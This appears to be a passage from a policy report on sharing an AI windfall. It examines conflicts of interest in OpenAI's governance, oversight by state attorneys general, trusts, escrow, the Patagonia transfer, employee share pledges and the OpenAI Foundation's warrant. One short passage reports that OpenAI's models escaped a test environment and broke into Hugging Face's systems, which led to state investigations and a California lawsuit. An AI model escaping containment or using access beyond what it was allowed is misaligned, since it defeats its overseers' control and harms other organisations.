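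Sam Altman owns no direct equity in OpenAI. But a trial document from Musk's lawsuit lists Altman's stakes in nine companies that had done business with OpenAI, according to Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026). The largest were $1.7 billion in the fusion company Helion Energy, $633 million in the financial software company Stripe and $258 million in Retro Biosciences, which works on anti-aging drugs.

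The House Oversight Committee (2026) wrote to Altman in May about press reports that he had proposed a further deal, in which OpenAI would invest about $500 million in Helion at a valuation of roughly $35 billion. Altman's $1.7 billion stake was about 31% of Helion at its previous valuation of $5.4 billion, so the deal would have raised the stake to about $11 billion on paper. If Helion had then failed completely, the Foundation's 22% share of OpenAI's loss would have been $110 million. Altman stood to gain about $9 billion on paper, which made him a poor judge of whether OpenAI should spend the $500 million. This doesn't prove that the price was unfair, and a company that needs so much electricity might do well to back a fusion plant.

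Altman responds that he stayed out of such decisions. He testified that he was "recused from it on both sides" when OpenAI and Helion signed an earlier agreement in 2024, and he left Helion's board in March 2026. But he took part in negotiating a $200 million data deal with Reddit, a company in which he held a large stake. According to GeekWire, he said the board had asked him to because he knew the most about it. He also said the board would approve any final terms.

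Recusal works best when the remaining directors have no ties of their own. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the company's first year under its new structure, says that Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, also runs Sierra, an OpenAI business partner. The review also lists Altman, Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo as shareholders in the chip maker Cerebras, and puts OpenAI's contract with Cerebras at $20 billion, while Reuters gives $10 billion. These ties vary a lot in importance. Altman's Cerebras stake, worth only $3.2 million, was too small to explain a deal of that size. Not For Private Gain notes that David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. Those companies would gain if OpenAI charged too little.

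Insiders can also buy a charity's assets for less than they are worth, which is how critics see the 2025 exchange, or have the charity pay for something the company would otherwise have paid for. In June 2026 the Foundation became a founding partner of RAISE US, a nonprofit that will help American workers adapt to AI. Not For Private Gain observed that Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appeared to be contributing from their businesses. The Foundation bears the full amount of its own contribution, but would have borne only about 22 cents of each dollar, through its shareholding, if OpenAI's company had paid instead.

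### Giving compared with assets

A charity that holds its shares forever and gives little away may be patient, or it may be serving the company. American private foundations must spend about 5% of their investment assets each year. Aprill's *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* explains why the OpenAI Foundation, despite its name, counts as a public charity. That status exempts it from the spending rule, the stricter rules on private foundations' dealings with insiders, and the limit on how much of a company a private foundation may own.

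The table compares the Foundation's giving with the value of its assets. The last three rows use the estimate of $190 billion for its shares in March 2026.

| Giving | Amount | Percentage of assets |
|---|---|---|
| Grants in 2025 | About $41 million | 0.02% |
| Planned for the year from March 2026 | At least $1 billion | 0.5% |
| What a private foundation would have to spend each year | $9.5 billion | 5% |
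| Pledge for health and AI resilience, with no published timetable | $25 billion | 13% |

The comparison in the first row is harsh, because the Foundation received its shares only at the end of October 2025. Almost all of that year's giving was a single round of $40.5 million for 208 nonprofits, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025). Still, the year's total was more than five times the $7.6 million the nonprofit gave in 2024.

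The Foundation plans to spend $1 billion in 2026, and at that rate its $25 billion pledge would take 25 years. Taylor defended the nonprofit's decision to trade away its claim on future profits by arguing that the exchange gave it major resources before AGI arrives. Altman has said he expects OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026. If both are right, the Foundation is spending far too slowly to get the benefit of that exchange.

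However, a charity that exists to share a windfall has good reason to hold its shares, and may be right to ignore the 5% rule. A foundation that sells 5% of its shares every year has 60% of them left after a decade. If the Foundation would otherwise own 13% of OpenAI after dilution, those sales would reduce its stake to about 8%. If OpenAI were then worth $10 trillion, the difference would be worth more than $500 billion.

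But holding the shares also suits the company's managers, because a friendly shareholder's votes make it harder for others to remove directors. Outsiders could more easily tell the two motives apart if the Foundation published a plan for when it would sell and what it would spend the money on. Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) reported that OpenAI declined to give a timeline for the $25 billion. Orson Aguilar, who helps lead a coalition of more than 60 critical organisations, asked whether the Foundation was "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk". OpenAI regards the close connection as an advantage, since the Foundation has more to give when the company succeeds. This doesn't address the critics' complaint, which is about who decides how to use the money.

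### Who can object

If directors cheat a company's shareholders, the shareholders can sue. A charity has no owners, and American courts generally don't let people sue just because they might benefit from its work. The OpenAI Foundation is meant to benefit all of humanity, so a looser rule would let anyone in the world take it to court. The restriction protects charities from excessive lawsuits, but it leaves very few people who can enforce the directors' duties.

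A director can sue over misconduct at a charity, but this check works only if someone on the board objects. In *Turner v. Victoria* (2023), the California Supreme Court decided that a director who brings such a suit can continue it after losing her seat. The OpenAI nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, so it is uncertain whether this ruling would help one of its directors.

Donors can sometimes sue too. Musk, who had given OpenAI $38 million, sued and accused Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust. A win could have forced OpenAI and Microsoft to pay up to $150 billion to the Foundation, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI CEO* (2026). In May 2026 an advisory jury took less than two hours to decide that he had sued too late, and the judge agreed, so the court never ruled on whether anyone had breached a trust. OpenAI's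 lawyers said that Musk had donated without conditions and had supported the creation of a for-profit subsidiary. Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and planned to appeal. Fortune (2026) reported that the judge thought an appeal might be difficult, because the timing was a question of fact and the jury had plenty of evidence.

The jury found that Musk had known about the conduct he complained of for more than three years before he sued in 2024. A time limit on suing is awkward for anyone watching a charity change gradually, because a donor who sues early can show little harm, but by the time the harm is obvious it may be too late to sue.

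OpenAI's shareholders have a narrower right. Holders of at least 2% of a Delaware public benefit corporation can sue its directors for neglecting its public purpose. At OpenAI's November valuation, a 2% stake is worth about $25 billion. Once the company is listed on a stock exchange, $2 million of shares will be enough, so a public offering would greatly increase the number of possible plaintiffs. However, they could enforce only the duties of the company's directors, so they could not sue because the Foundation was giving too little or selling its shares too cheaply.

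### Attorneys general

Oversight therefore falls mostly to state attorneys general. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, and OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to WGMD's *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization*. California's attorney general supervises charities that do business or hold assets in the state, wherever they are incorporated. Both can investigate a charity and ask a court to stop a transaction, recover lost money or remove directors. California's has ten years to sue, which reduces the timing problem that defeated Musk.

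The attorneys general can use these powers over OpenAI's business only through the charity. Tyler Whitmer, a campaigner at Not For Private Gain, explains in 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI* that the December 2024 plan would have greatly weakened these powers by separating the business from the charity. By keeping the nonprofit in control, the attorneys general also kept much of their own authority over the company.

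State charity regulators have few staff. Lott, Boris and colleagues (2016), in *State Regulation and Enforcement in the Charitable Sector*, counted about 355 full-time staff overseeing charities across all the states. The country had more than a million charities, or roughly 3,000 for each staff member. Nearly a third of the offices had less than one full-time employee. These figures are ten years old, but even a much larger staff would have trouble valuing claims on an AI company's future profits.

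### The California memorandum

The memorandum the California Attorney General signed in October 2025 eases this shortage. The Foundation must give 21 days' written notice before it consents to a major change in its control of the company or in the mission, or to moving either headquarters out of California. The attorney general may hire experts to review any of these, and the Foundation must pay them.

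Three weeks is short, considering that Delaware's review of the 2025 exchange took more than a year. But the period doesn't begin until the notice includes all the material facts, and it is long enough to ask a court for an injunction. The attorney general has no veto under the memorandum, so without a court order the Foundation can go ahead when the period ends.

The memorandum also requires members of the Foundation's strategy committee to be available for meetings twice a year, and the company's senior staff every quarter. Either side can take a dispute to a court in San Francisco, and neither can end the agreement alone.

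These terms protect the Foundation's control much better than its money. They don't require notice before the company signs a contract with a director's other business, or before the Foundation sells its ordinary shares (though general charity law may require notice of a very large sale). They set no minimum for grants. The company must have a conflict-of-interest policy and a majority of independent directors, but its own board decides who is independent. Directors who sit on both boards must attend annual training on their duty to the mission, and the company's chief compliance officer helps provide that training.

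### The first year

Not For Private Gain checked OpenAI's 20 commitments in September 2026. It could confirm only five as fulfilled, and presumed that OpenAI was keeping another eight because nothing public suggested otherwise. The table lists the commitments that matter most for insider capture, updated for an appointment OpenAI made that month.

| Commitment | What outsiders know |
|---|---|
| A second director who serves only on the nonprofit's board, within a year | Fulfilled in September 2026 |
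| A safety committee that can delay or stop the release of AI models | It has formally requested two delays |
| Free staff and resources for the Foundation | OpenAI has not published the agreement, and critics found no staff dedicated to overseeing the company |
| Audit, pay and nominating committees made up of independent directors | No public confirmation as of September |
| An annual public report on the mission | Not yet published as of September |

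The new director is Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. He joined the safety committee, which is chaired by Zico Kolter, the other director who sits only on the nonprofit's board. *OpenAI Report Card* calls the appointment "the bare minimum". However, Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, and that the world should judge developers by results it can verify.

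Two directors can't outvote the other nine, but they could still protect the Foundation if the nine recused themselves whenever it negotiated with the company, for example over a sale of shares. The memorandum doesn't require that. Both directors are experts on AI, and neither joined to look after the Foundation's investments.

Kolter testified in May that the committee met no resistance when it used its authority, and that its requests for more information had delayed other releases too. His testimony is evidence that the nonprofit's powers work, though OpenAI hasn't disclosed which models the committee delayed or why. In July, OpenAI revealed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The public doesn't know whether the committee had heard about the warning signs beforehand. The committee's members are part-time, and Taylor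 testified that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization", while the company "ensures safety".

State officials have since paid much more attention to OpenAI, but mostly on other subjects. In June, 42 attorneys general were investigating how it treated users, their data and children (Stan, 2026, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*). OpenAI said it would "engage constructively". After the Hugging Face incident, 15 states jointly demanded transparency from OpenAI (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*), and Alabama opened its own investigation. OpenAI replied that it was conducting a thorough review with outside advisers and would publish its findings (Insurance Journal, 2026, *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach*).

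California sued OpenAI in mid-November. The state accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). It also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling its investigations, according to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026). The stonewalling charge matters for the Foundation too, because California relied on information from OpenAI when it accepted the 2025 exchange and will depend on the company for most of what it learns at the quarterly meetings.

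Ten Republican attorneys general separately asked the US securities regulator in May to examine Altman's investments before OpenAI's public offering. Their interest may be partly partisan, but a public offering would improve oversight because listed companies must disclose large dealings with their own directors.

State interests, as well as party, can influence an attorney general. Most attorneys general are elected by voters in one state, while the OpenAI Foundation's beneficiaries live all over the world. The memorandum's first commitment is to keep both headquarters in California, and its preamble mentions thousands of jobs and more than $1 billion a year for the state's economy. State officials ordinarily care about such benefits, but these don't help people elsewhere who are supposed to share an AI windfall.

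### Hershey and the health insurers

In Pennsylvania in 2002, an attorney general's concern for local people cost a charity a lot of money. A trust that supports a school for poor children owned about 31% of the chocolate maker Hershey and controlled about 77% of the votes. More than half of the trust's wealth was in Hershey, so in July the trust's board decided to look for a buyer. Residents of the town of Hershey feared for their jobs and protested. The attorney general, Mike Fisher, who was running for governor, asked a court to stop the sale and won an injunction within about six weeks. The chewing-gum maker Wrigley offered $12.5 billion for the company, but the board turned it down in September.

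Klick and Sitkoff (2008), in *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control*, used changes in Hershey's share price to estimate the cost of blocking the sale. Adjusted for market movements, the shares rose by more than 25% on news of the possible sale and fell by nearly 12% when the board abandoned it. They estimated that shareholders lost about $2.7 billion, including roughly $850 million lost by the trust. This leaves out whatever the town gained by keeping its main employer, but the trust existed for the children, who had no say in whether to pay for those jobs. An attorney general's power to stop insiders from selling too cheaply can also be used to stop honest trustees from selling at a very good price.

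California's health insurers provide a better model for keeping insiders out. In 1993 Blue Cross of California, then a nonprofit, moved most of its business into a for-profit subsidiary called WellPoint, much as OpenAI did in 2019. State regulators insisted that the public receive the value of the charity's assets, and in 1996 Blue Cross's conversion endowed two new foundations, the California Endowment and the California Health Care Foundation, with about $3 billion in cash and shares. Both foundations had boards separate from the company's. In the Chronicle of Philanthropy, Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation contrasts this separation with OpenAI and its Foundation, which she describes as "tied together, not just at the hips but at the ankles".

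The insurers' foundations did not keep control of the companies, and they sold their shares to pay for their work. An AI foundation that did the same would lose most of its claim on a later windfall. But an AI foundation could have an independent board while keeping its shares and votes. The OpenAI Foundation could keep its Class N stock and fill its board with people who have no role in the company. California and Delaware required only two such directors. These directors would know less about the business than the company's directors do, but Kolter already has the right to attend the company's board meetings and see its directors' papers, and OpenAI could give the others the same access.

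## Trusts, escrow and transfers that cannot be revoked

Even an independent board can give away too much. OpenAI's nonprofit owned its claim on future profits outright, so its directors could trade it. If a developer wants to prevent its future managers from reclaiming shares and recipients from handing them back, it can place the shares in a trust whose terms restrict everyone involved.

### How an irrevocable trust works

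The giver signs a deed that names a trustee, sets out what the shares are for and says that the giver can't take them back. The deed needs to say this because in most American states the giver could otherwise cancel the trust. The giver then transfers the shares, and the company enters the trustee in its register as their owner. Until then, the giver has only promised a gift.

After the transfer, the trustee legally owns the shares but must use them as the deed directs. It can't profit from them personally, and it must keep them separate from its own property, so the trustee's creditors have no claim on the shares if it goes bankrupt.

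These duties mean little unless someone can take the trustee to court. Beneficiaries can do so in an ordinary trust, and attorneys general in a charitable one. A purpose trust, which serves a stated aim instead of named people, may have neither to enforce it. If a developer's founders put shares in trust "to keep the company independent", nobody has a personal right to the shares, and the aim probably isn't charitable. English courts have refused to uphold most trusts of this kind since the early nineteenth century. Other places allow them if somebody, usually called an enforcer, is appointed to sue a trustee who departs from the purpose.

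| Law | Who can enforce a non-charitable purpose trust | How long it can last |
|---|---|---|
| England | Nobody, so most are invalid | – |
| US states with the standard uniform rule | A person named in the deed or chosen by a court | 21 years |
| Delaware | The same | Forever, if it holds shares |
| Oregon (stewardship trusts) | An enforcer, alongside a committee that directs the trustee | Forever |
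| Jersey | An enforcer who is not also the trustee | Forever |
| Cayman Islands (STAR trusts) | Only the enforcer, even if the trust also has beneficiaries | Forever |

The 21-year limit is a serious drawback for sharing an AI windfall, because a trust created in 2026 would end in 2047, possibly just as the profits arrived. A foreign trust can avoid the limit, but it doesn't protect the shares from the developer's own government, which controls the law they exist under.

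### How a permanent trust can still change

"Irrevocable" means only that the giver can't cancel the trust. A court can change its terms if the purpose becomes impossible or wasteful. The deed may let an outsider, often called a protector, replace the trustee, amend the purpose or place the trust under another country's law. Some laws also let trustees move the assets into a new trust with different terms, which lawyers call decanting. Anyone assessing a trust therefore needs to read its deed, which founders rarely publish.

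Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust that appoints most of the company's directors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the company's filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. But purpose trusts are unusually durable in one respect. Under English law, adult beneficiaries who are together entitled to everything in a trust can end it and divide the property, but a purpose trust has no such beneficiaries.

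The giver's creditors can undo a transfer too. If a founder gives away shares while unable to pay existing debts, creditors in most American states have about four years to recover them, even from an honest trustee. After the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, its bankruptcy managers pursued charities that had taken its money, and one group, Effective Ventures, agreed to return about $27 million. FTX also owned Anthropic shares, which the managers sold in 2024 for roughly $1.3 billion. If FTX had put those shares in a charitable trust shortly before it failed, its customers could probably have recovered them.

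### Shares in escrow

A developer may be unwilling to give up shares for good when the windfall may never come. It can instead deposit them with an escrow agent, usually a bank, which hands them over only if an agreed condition is met.

The invented developer from the first section is worth $400 billion and has one billion shares. In 2027 it deposits 50 million of them, or 5%, with a bank. If the developer's annual profits pass $100 billion before 2047, the bank must give the shares to a foundation. Otherwise, it must return them. The agreement names an accounting firm, chosen by the foundation, to certify the profits. In 2035 the developer earns $120 billion and is worth $2.4 trillion. The accounting firm certifies the profits, and the bank transfers the shares, now worth $120 billion, to the foundation.

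The arrangement costs the developer much less than an outright gift. If its directors see a 5% chance of passing the threshold and think the shares would then be worth about $100 billion, the expected cost is $5 billion, compared with $20 billion for giving the shares away today.

| Weakness of a bare promise | After the deposit |
|---|---|
| New managers refuse to pay | The bank can release the shares without their consent |
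| A judge puts a low value on the lost chance of a windfall | The judge can order the bank to deliver the shares themselves |
| The firm keeps its reported profits below the threshold | Remains |
| The firm sells its AI business before the windfall | Remains, unless a sale also triggers the release |
| The recipient agrees to cancel the deal | Remains |

A single threshold makes the third problem worse. A developer about to report $101 billion of profit would lose shares worth roughly $101 billion. By spending another $2 billion on research, it could report $99 billion and keep the shares for at least another year. The company's average market value over a year would be a better trigger, and a firm with shares already in escrow would not need cash to pay.

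The agreement needs a separate clause for takeovers. If a larger group buys the developer for $2 trillion, the bank receives $100 billion for the deposited shares. The buyer could then move the AI business elsewhere, wait until 2047 without passing the profit threshold, and collect the $100 billion. New share issues could also dilute the deposited shares, a problem that a promise of profits avoids.

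A dispute helps whoever benefits from delay, because escrow agents avoid taking sides. If the developer contests the accountants' certificate, the bank will usually hold the shares or ask a court to decide who gets them. The agreement can reduce the risk of delay by making the certificate final except for obvious errors and by requiring the bank to act within a month unless a judge forbids it.

If the depositor goes bankrupt, escrow generally protects the shares from creditors, who get only the depositor's right to recover them if the condition for release is not met. The bankruptcy case may still delay the release. When a company deposits its own shares, its bankruptcy will probably make them worthless anyway. The protection matters more when a founder makes the deposit, because a founder can go bankrupt while the company thrives.

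The last row of the table is the most worrying, given what happened to OpenAI's profit cap. An escrow agent normally returns the property if both sides tell it to. OpenAI's nonprofit agreed to give up its claim, so escrow would not have protected that claim. A trust is safer because the trustee must follow the deed even if the developer and the intended recipient both want something else, and an enforcer can sue if the trustee doesn't. The developer could transfer the 50 million shares to a trustee immediately, with the same condition written into the deed.

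### Patagonia

In 2022, the family of Yvon Chouinard, founder of the outdoor clothing company Patagonia, gave the whole company to a purpose trust and a nonprofit, in very unequal shares. Chouinard had considered selling the company or listing it on a stock exchange, but he wrote in a letter published by Patagonia that a listing would have been a "disaster".

| Recipient | Share of the company | Votes | Value if the company was worth $3 billion |
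|---|---|---|---|
| Patagonia Purpose Trust | 2% | All | $60 million |
| Holdfast Collective | 98% | None | $2.94 billion |

The trust chooses the directors and controls changes to the charter, according to The NonProfit Times' *Patagonia Founder Transfers Ownership To Boost Climate Advocacy*. Holdfast receives almost all the dividends and spends them on fighting environmental damage. It is a 501(c)(4) organisation, a type of American nonprofit that can campaign for political candidates but can't offer donors an income tax deduction. The family reportedly owed about $17.5 million in gift tax on the voting shares.

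The division lets Patagonia raise money without losing its independence, since it could sell new non-voting shares and dilute only Holdfast's stake. But Holdfast can't elect directors who would pay it more, so its income depends on people chosen by the trust. Kenan Institute's *Is Patagonia’s Yvon Chouinard a Stakeholder Capitalist or an Altruist?* explains that the family and a small group of close advisers oversee that trust. The Chouinards permanently gave up the profits but kept considerable influence over the size of the payments.

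In September 2022 Patagonia projected an annual dividend of about $100 million (The Washington Times, 2022). That was ambitious, because press estimates put the company's total annual profit at about the same amount, which would have left little to reinvest. The New York Times reported in January 2024 that about $71 million of Patagonia's earnings had gone to conservation and political causes since the transfer, or about $53 million a year. Grants can lag behind dividends, so the company may still have paid as much as it projected. Patagonia's example shows that an irrevocable gift of shares can start producing money for its purpose within months.

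An AI developer could adopt Patagonia's legal structure but would struggle to give away as large a share of the company. The Chouinards owned all of Patagonia and needed nobody else's consent, whereas Anthropic's seven founders together own only about a tenth of their company. Patagonia, like the Danish companies, can also fund its growth from its profits, which an AI developer would find hard to do.

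### Gifts of AI company shares

Individual employees and investors can give away their own shares without asking the other owners to give up anything. Many use a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity that specialises in holding donations. The charity becomes the legal owner of the shares, and the donor can only recommend which other charities should receive the money. The donor can't take the gift back. Donors normally get a tax deduction in the year of the gift, even if the money stays in the account for decades.

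Anthropic encourages such gifts by matching them with its own shares. Employees who joined before 2025 could reportedly pledge up to half of their equity, and the company would add three shares for each one pledged. The Verge's *OpenAI is finally letting employees donate their equity to charity* cites Anthropic's careers page for the offer to later recruits, which was a one-for-one match on up to a quarter of their equity. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that about half of the staff take part and that plan documents filed with the company's share offering confirm both matching rates.

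The older terms are much more generous than the newer ones. If an early employee with 100,000 shares pledges half of them, the company contributes 150,000 more, so charities receive 200,000 shares, worth $17.5 million at the closing price of $87.64 on November 23, 2026. A newer employee with the same number of shares can direct at most 50,000 to charity under the match, worth $4.4 million.

TechCrunch estimated that employees had pledged $23 billion in shares, which the company would match with $53 billion at a share price of $95. These totals imply that about $15 billion of the pledges qualify for the three-for-one match and $8 billion for the one-for-one match. *Anthropic's Record IPO Could Route $156 Billion to Charity* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the estimate is based on more than 550 million shares that Anthropic reserved for pledges made before September 30. Those shares are about 3%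 of the company, and all shareholders bear the cost through dilution. *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* (Weinberg) reports that Anthropic had already shown prospective investors a large non-cash expense for its charitable commitments.

Most of this giving is still only promised, because Anthropic's public offering came with a temporary ban on transfers that prevents many employees from selling or giving away the bulk of their shares until spring 2027. One employee has described the pledge as legally binding, which would make it much firmer than the founders' revocable pledges, but only shares that have reached a charity cannot be taken back. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that the company pays its match in Class N shares.

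Even after a donor gives to a donor-advised fund, the law does not require the fund to pass on a minimum amount to working charities each year. Adam Nash, who runs the donor-advised fund company Daffy, expects AI employees to give faster than earlier generations of rich donors. He may be right, but Daffy is one of Anthropic's partners in the scheme.

Employees of a private company may need its permission to give away their shares. OpenAI eventually let current and former staff donate eligible shares, but a source told The Verge that it did so about 18 months later than promised. Outside investors can have more freedom. Pollard notes that Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, early investors in Anthropic, moved their stake to a nonprofit in 2025 without waiting for the company to go public, because they didn't want to profit personally.

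Anthropic's own Public Benefit Fund is much easier to reverse. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) describes it as a wholly owned company, a form Anthropic chose so that it could switch between kinds of giving. The fund's shares were worth about $74 billion on November 23. They remain under Anthropic's control because a sole owner can normally direct what its subsidiary does with its assets. The board may decide to add another 2% of Anthropic each time the company's value rises by 50%. TechCrunch counted the fund as $80 billion of its $156 billion estimate for Anthropic's charitable commitments, so Anthropic could still redirect slightly more than half of that total.

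### Keep the shares or sell them

American tax law penalizes some charities for keeping large shareholdings. A private foundation and its insiders, including major donors and their families, may together generally own no more than 20% of a company's voting shares, or 35% if unrelated people control the company. The foundation may hold non-voting shares only while those insiders own 20% or less of the votes. Congress introduced the rule in 1969 because business owners were using foundations to keep control of their companies while giving little to charity. A foundation that receives too many shares as a gift has five years to sell the excess, and sometimes ten. After that it owes an annual tax of 10% of the excess, which rises to 200% if it still has not sold.

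Holdfast could not have kept its shares as a private foundation. The trust overseen by its donors holds all the votes, so nearly all of the $2.94 billion in shares would have counted as excess and incurred an initial tax of about $290 million a year. The rule doesn't cover 501(c)(4) organisations or most public charities, including the OpenAI Foundation. For this rule, the tax authorities measure votes by the power to elect directors, and the Foundation's Class N stock elects all of them. If the Foundation lost its public charity status, it would probably have to give up control as well as sell ordinary shares.

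Small holdings are exempt, so a foundation can keep up to 2% of a company's votes and value regardless of how much its donors own. An Anthropic founder who gave 80% of about 240 million shares to a foundation would transfer a little over 1% of the company, well within the limit. Donor-advised funds face the same rule as private foundations, but few employees own enough for it to affect them.

Since 2018 a foundation may also own an entire business, under an exception that Congress wrote with the food company Newman's Own in mind. The foundation must own all the voting shares and must not have bought them. Donors and their relatives can't run the business, which must give all its profits to charity apart from reasonable reserves. An AI developer that needs outside shareholders with voting rights, or puts most of its profits into data centres, could not meet those conditions.

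American trust law normally requires trustees to spread their investments unless the trust deed or special circumstances justify keeping one large holding. A trust meant to share an AI windfall should therefore state that the trustee may keep the developer's shares. Otherwise, the trustee may feel obliged to sell them early to avoid a lawsuit.

Keeping all of a trust's money in one company is very risky. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on November 19 and closed at $87.64 two trading days later, a fall of 21%. But a trust that moved its money into an ordinary diversified fund would give up most of the windfall. Suppose a trust sells its 5% stake in the invented developer for $20 billion and buys a fund that has 2% of its money in the developer. If the developer's value then grows from $400 billion to $10 trillion without dilution, the trust's share of the fund's holding in the developer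 will be worth $10 billion, whereas its original stake would have been worth $500 billion.

The trust could instead spread its money across AI developers. Suppose four equally promising companies have the same market value, and one will reach $10 trillion while the others fail. A trust with 5% of one company has a 25% chance of $500 billion and otherwise gets nothing. If it exchanges that stake for 1.25% of each company, it will have $125 billion whichever one wins. The expected value is the same, but people who need the money to replace lost wages should much prefer the certain amount. The trust must make the exchange before share prices reflect which company is winning, and it must be able to buy shares in the rivals.

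### When the giver chose badly

The main objection to irrevocable transfers is that they make mistakes permanent. A trust created in 2026 to retrain workers would be of little use if AI could soon do the jobs they had retrained for. The giver may also choose the wrong trustee, or a developer whose products turn out to be dangerous.

Beryl Buck, a Californian who died in 1975, left oil company shares worth around $10 million to help people in Marin County, one of the richest counties in the state. Shell bought the oil company in 1979, and the bequest grew to more than $250 million. The San Francisco Foundation, which managed the money, asked a court to let it spend some of it in poorer counties nearby. The court refused in 1986 because the money could still be spent in Marin, even if it could have done more good elsewhere. Buck had chosen a purpose suited to a modest gift, and nobody could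 change it after the shares rose in value.

The usual way to keep an irrevocable trust flexible is to leave some decisions to the trustees. Only the giver needs to be bound, so the deed can set a broad aim, such as relieving hardship caused by AI, and let trustees choose between training, cash payments and whatever else becomes useful. They can also decide when to sell the shares. The deed can require both the enforcer and a court to approve larger changes to the purpose.

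A broad purpose gives trustees discretion but is harder to enforce. An enforcer could easily prove that a trustee had spent the trust's money on itself, but it would be much harder to prove that paying the developer billions of dollars to give the public free AI subscriptions was a poor way to help humanity. The deed can prevent such payments more directly by permanently barring any payment to the developer, its managers and businesses they own, while leaving the trustees free to choose among all other recipients.

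## Securities that pay only if AI brings explosive growth

Giving away shares costs a developer a lot even if no AI windfall comes. Giving a foundation a security that pays heavily in a windfall and nothing otherwise would cost much less. Such a security lies between a promise and a present transfer. The foundation owns it from the first day, can usually sell it or put it in a trust, and needn't fear that the giver will take it back. But the foundation doesn't have the money yet, and it still depends on the issuer to pay if a windfall comes.

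| Security | What the holder gets | Who must deliver |
|---|---|---|
| Warrant | New shares, if the share price passes a set level | The company, at the expense of its other shareholders |
| Far out-of-the-money call option | The right to buy existing shares at a price far above today's | The investor or bank that sold the option |
| Growth-linked bond | Extra payments if national output grows fast enough | Usually a government |

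Suppose a foundation holds options to buy 50 million of the invented developer's one billion shares at $4,000 each, ten times today's price. If the developer reaches $10 trillion, each share is worth $10,000 and the options are worth $300 billion, compared with $500 billion if the foundation had owned the shares outright. If the developer stops at $4 trillion, the options are worth nothing, while the shares would be worth $200 billion. Exchange-traded options usually expire within about three years, so the foundation would have to negotiate longer ones privately.

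### The OpenAI Foundation's warrant

The OpenAI Foundation received a warrant in October 2025, in addition to its 26% stake. OpenAI describes it as a right to "significant additional equity" if the share price increases more than tenfold after 15 years. The further the price exceeds the set level at that point, the more shares the Foundation gets. OpenAI has not published the number of shares, so investors can't estimate how much the warrant might dilute them, as Rolfes (2026) points out in *An Eye on OpenAI*. Rolfes expects the company to leave the number out of its public offering documents too.

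The Foundation's 2025 tax filing includes $26.8 billion of rights to shares, which are almost certainly this warrant. The New York Times report quoted by Slashdot treats the rights as separate from the 26% stake, and OpenAI describes the warrant the same way. The Chinese technology site IT Home (2026) describes the filing's $167 billion total as equity and warrants. OpenAI's account of the Foundation's holdings mentions no other right to further shares.

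That valuation gives a rough idea of the warrant's size. If the Foundation used the standard formula for pricing options, with a 4% interest rate and annual volatility (a measure of how much the share price moves) of 60%, each share under the warrant would be worth about 52% of an ordinary share. The warrant would then cover shares equal to about 10% of the company. With volatility of 40%, it would cover about 23%. The Foundation probably wouldn't receive all of these shares, because many warrants let the holder pay nothing and receive only shares worth its gain above the set price. On those terms, the Foundation would get a sixth of the shares if the price rose twelvefold, and half if it rose twentyfold.

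Transformer reported that OpenAI has cited the warrant in response to criticism that the nonprofit received too little. A warrant over 10% of the company would be a weak answer. In the earlier example of a $10 trillion company with $1 trillion of capped claims, the nonprofit's old claim on profits was worth $6.4 trillion more than its 26% stake. If OpenAI reached $10 trillion without issuing more shares, the warrant would add about $500 billion.

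It would add less if OpenAI kept selling shares. A company's valuation rises when it sells new shares, even if the share price stays the same, so OpenAI's valuation would have to rise more than tenfold for its share price to rise tenfold. The table starts from the exchange in October 2025 and ignores shares issued to employees, which would raise the required valuation further.

| Event | Company's valuation | Valuation compared with October 2025 | Share price compared with October 2025 |
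|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange of October 2025 | $500 billion | 1 | 1 |
| Funding round of March 2026 | $852 billion | 1.7 times | 1.5 times |
| Funding round of November 2026 | $1.27 trillion | 2.5 times | 2.1 times |
| Tenfold share price, with no more new shares | $5.9 trillion | 12 times | 10 times |
| Tenfold share price, after five more rounds of 10% dilution | $10 trillion | 20 times | 10 times |

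In the last row, OpenAI is worth $10 trillion and the warrant only just starts to pay. But the warrant could also pay without an AI windfall, because the share price has to rise by only a little under 12% a year from November's level to reach the target in October 2040. That is not far above the long-run return on American shares. Large dividends would hold the price down, and the warrant's unpublished terms may or may not adjust for them.

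OpenAI's description of the warrant partly addresses the concern in Not For Private Gain that the warrant rewards speed over caution. The warrant ties the Foundation's resources to the company's "long-term value", and the payout depends on the share price at the end of the 15 years. The Foundation gains nothing extra if the price reaches the target in 2030 instead of 2040, so a delay of a few months should cost it little unless OpenAI loses its lead.

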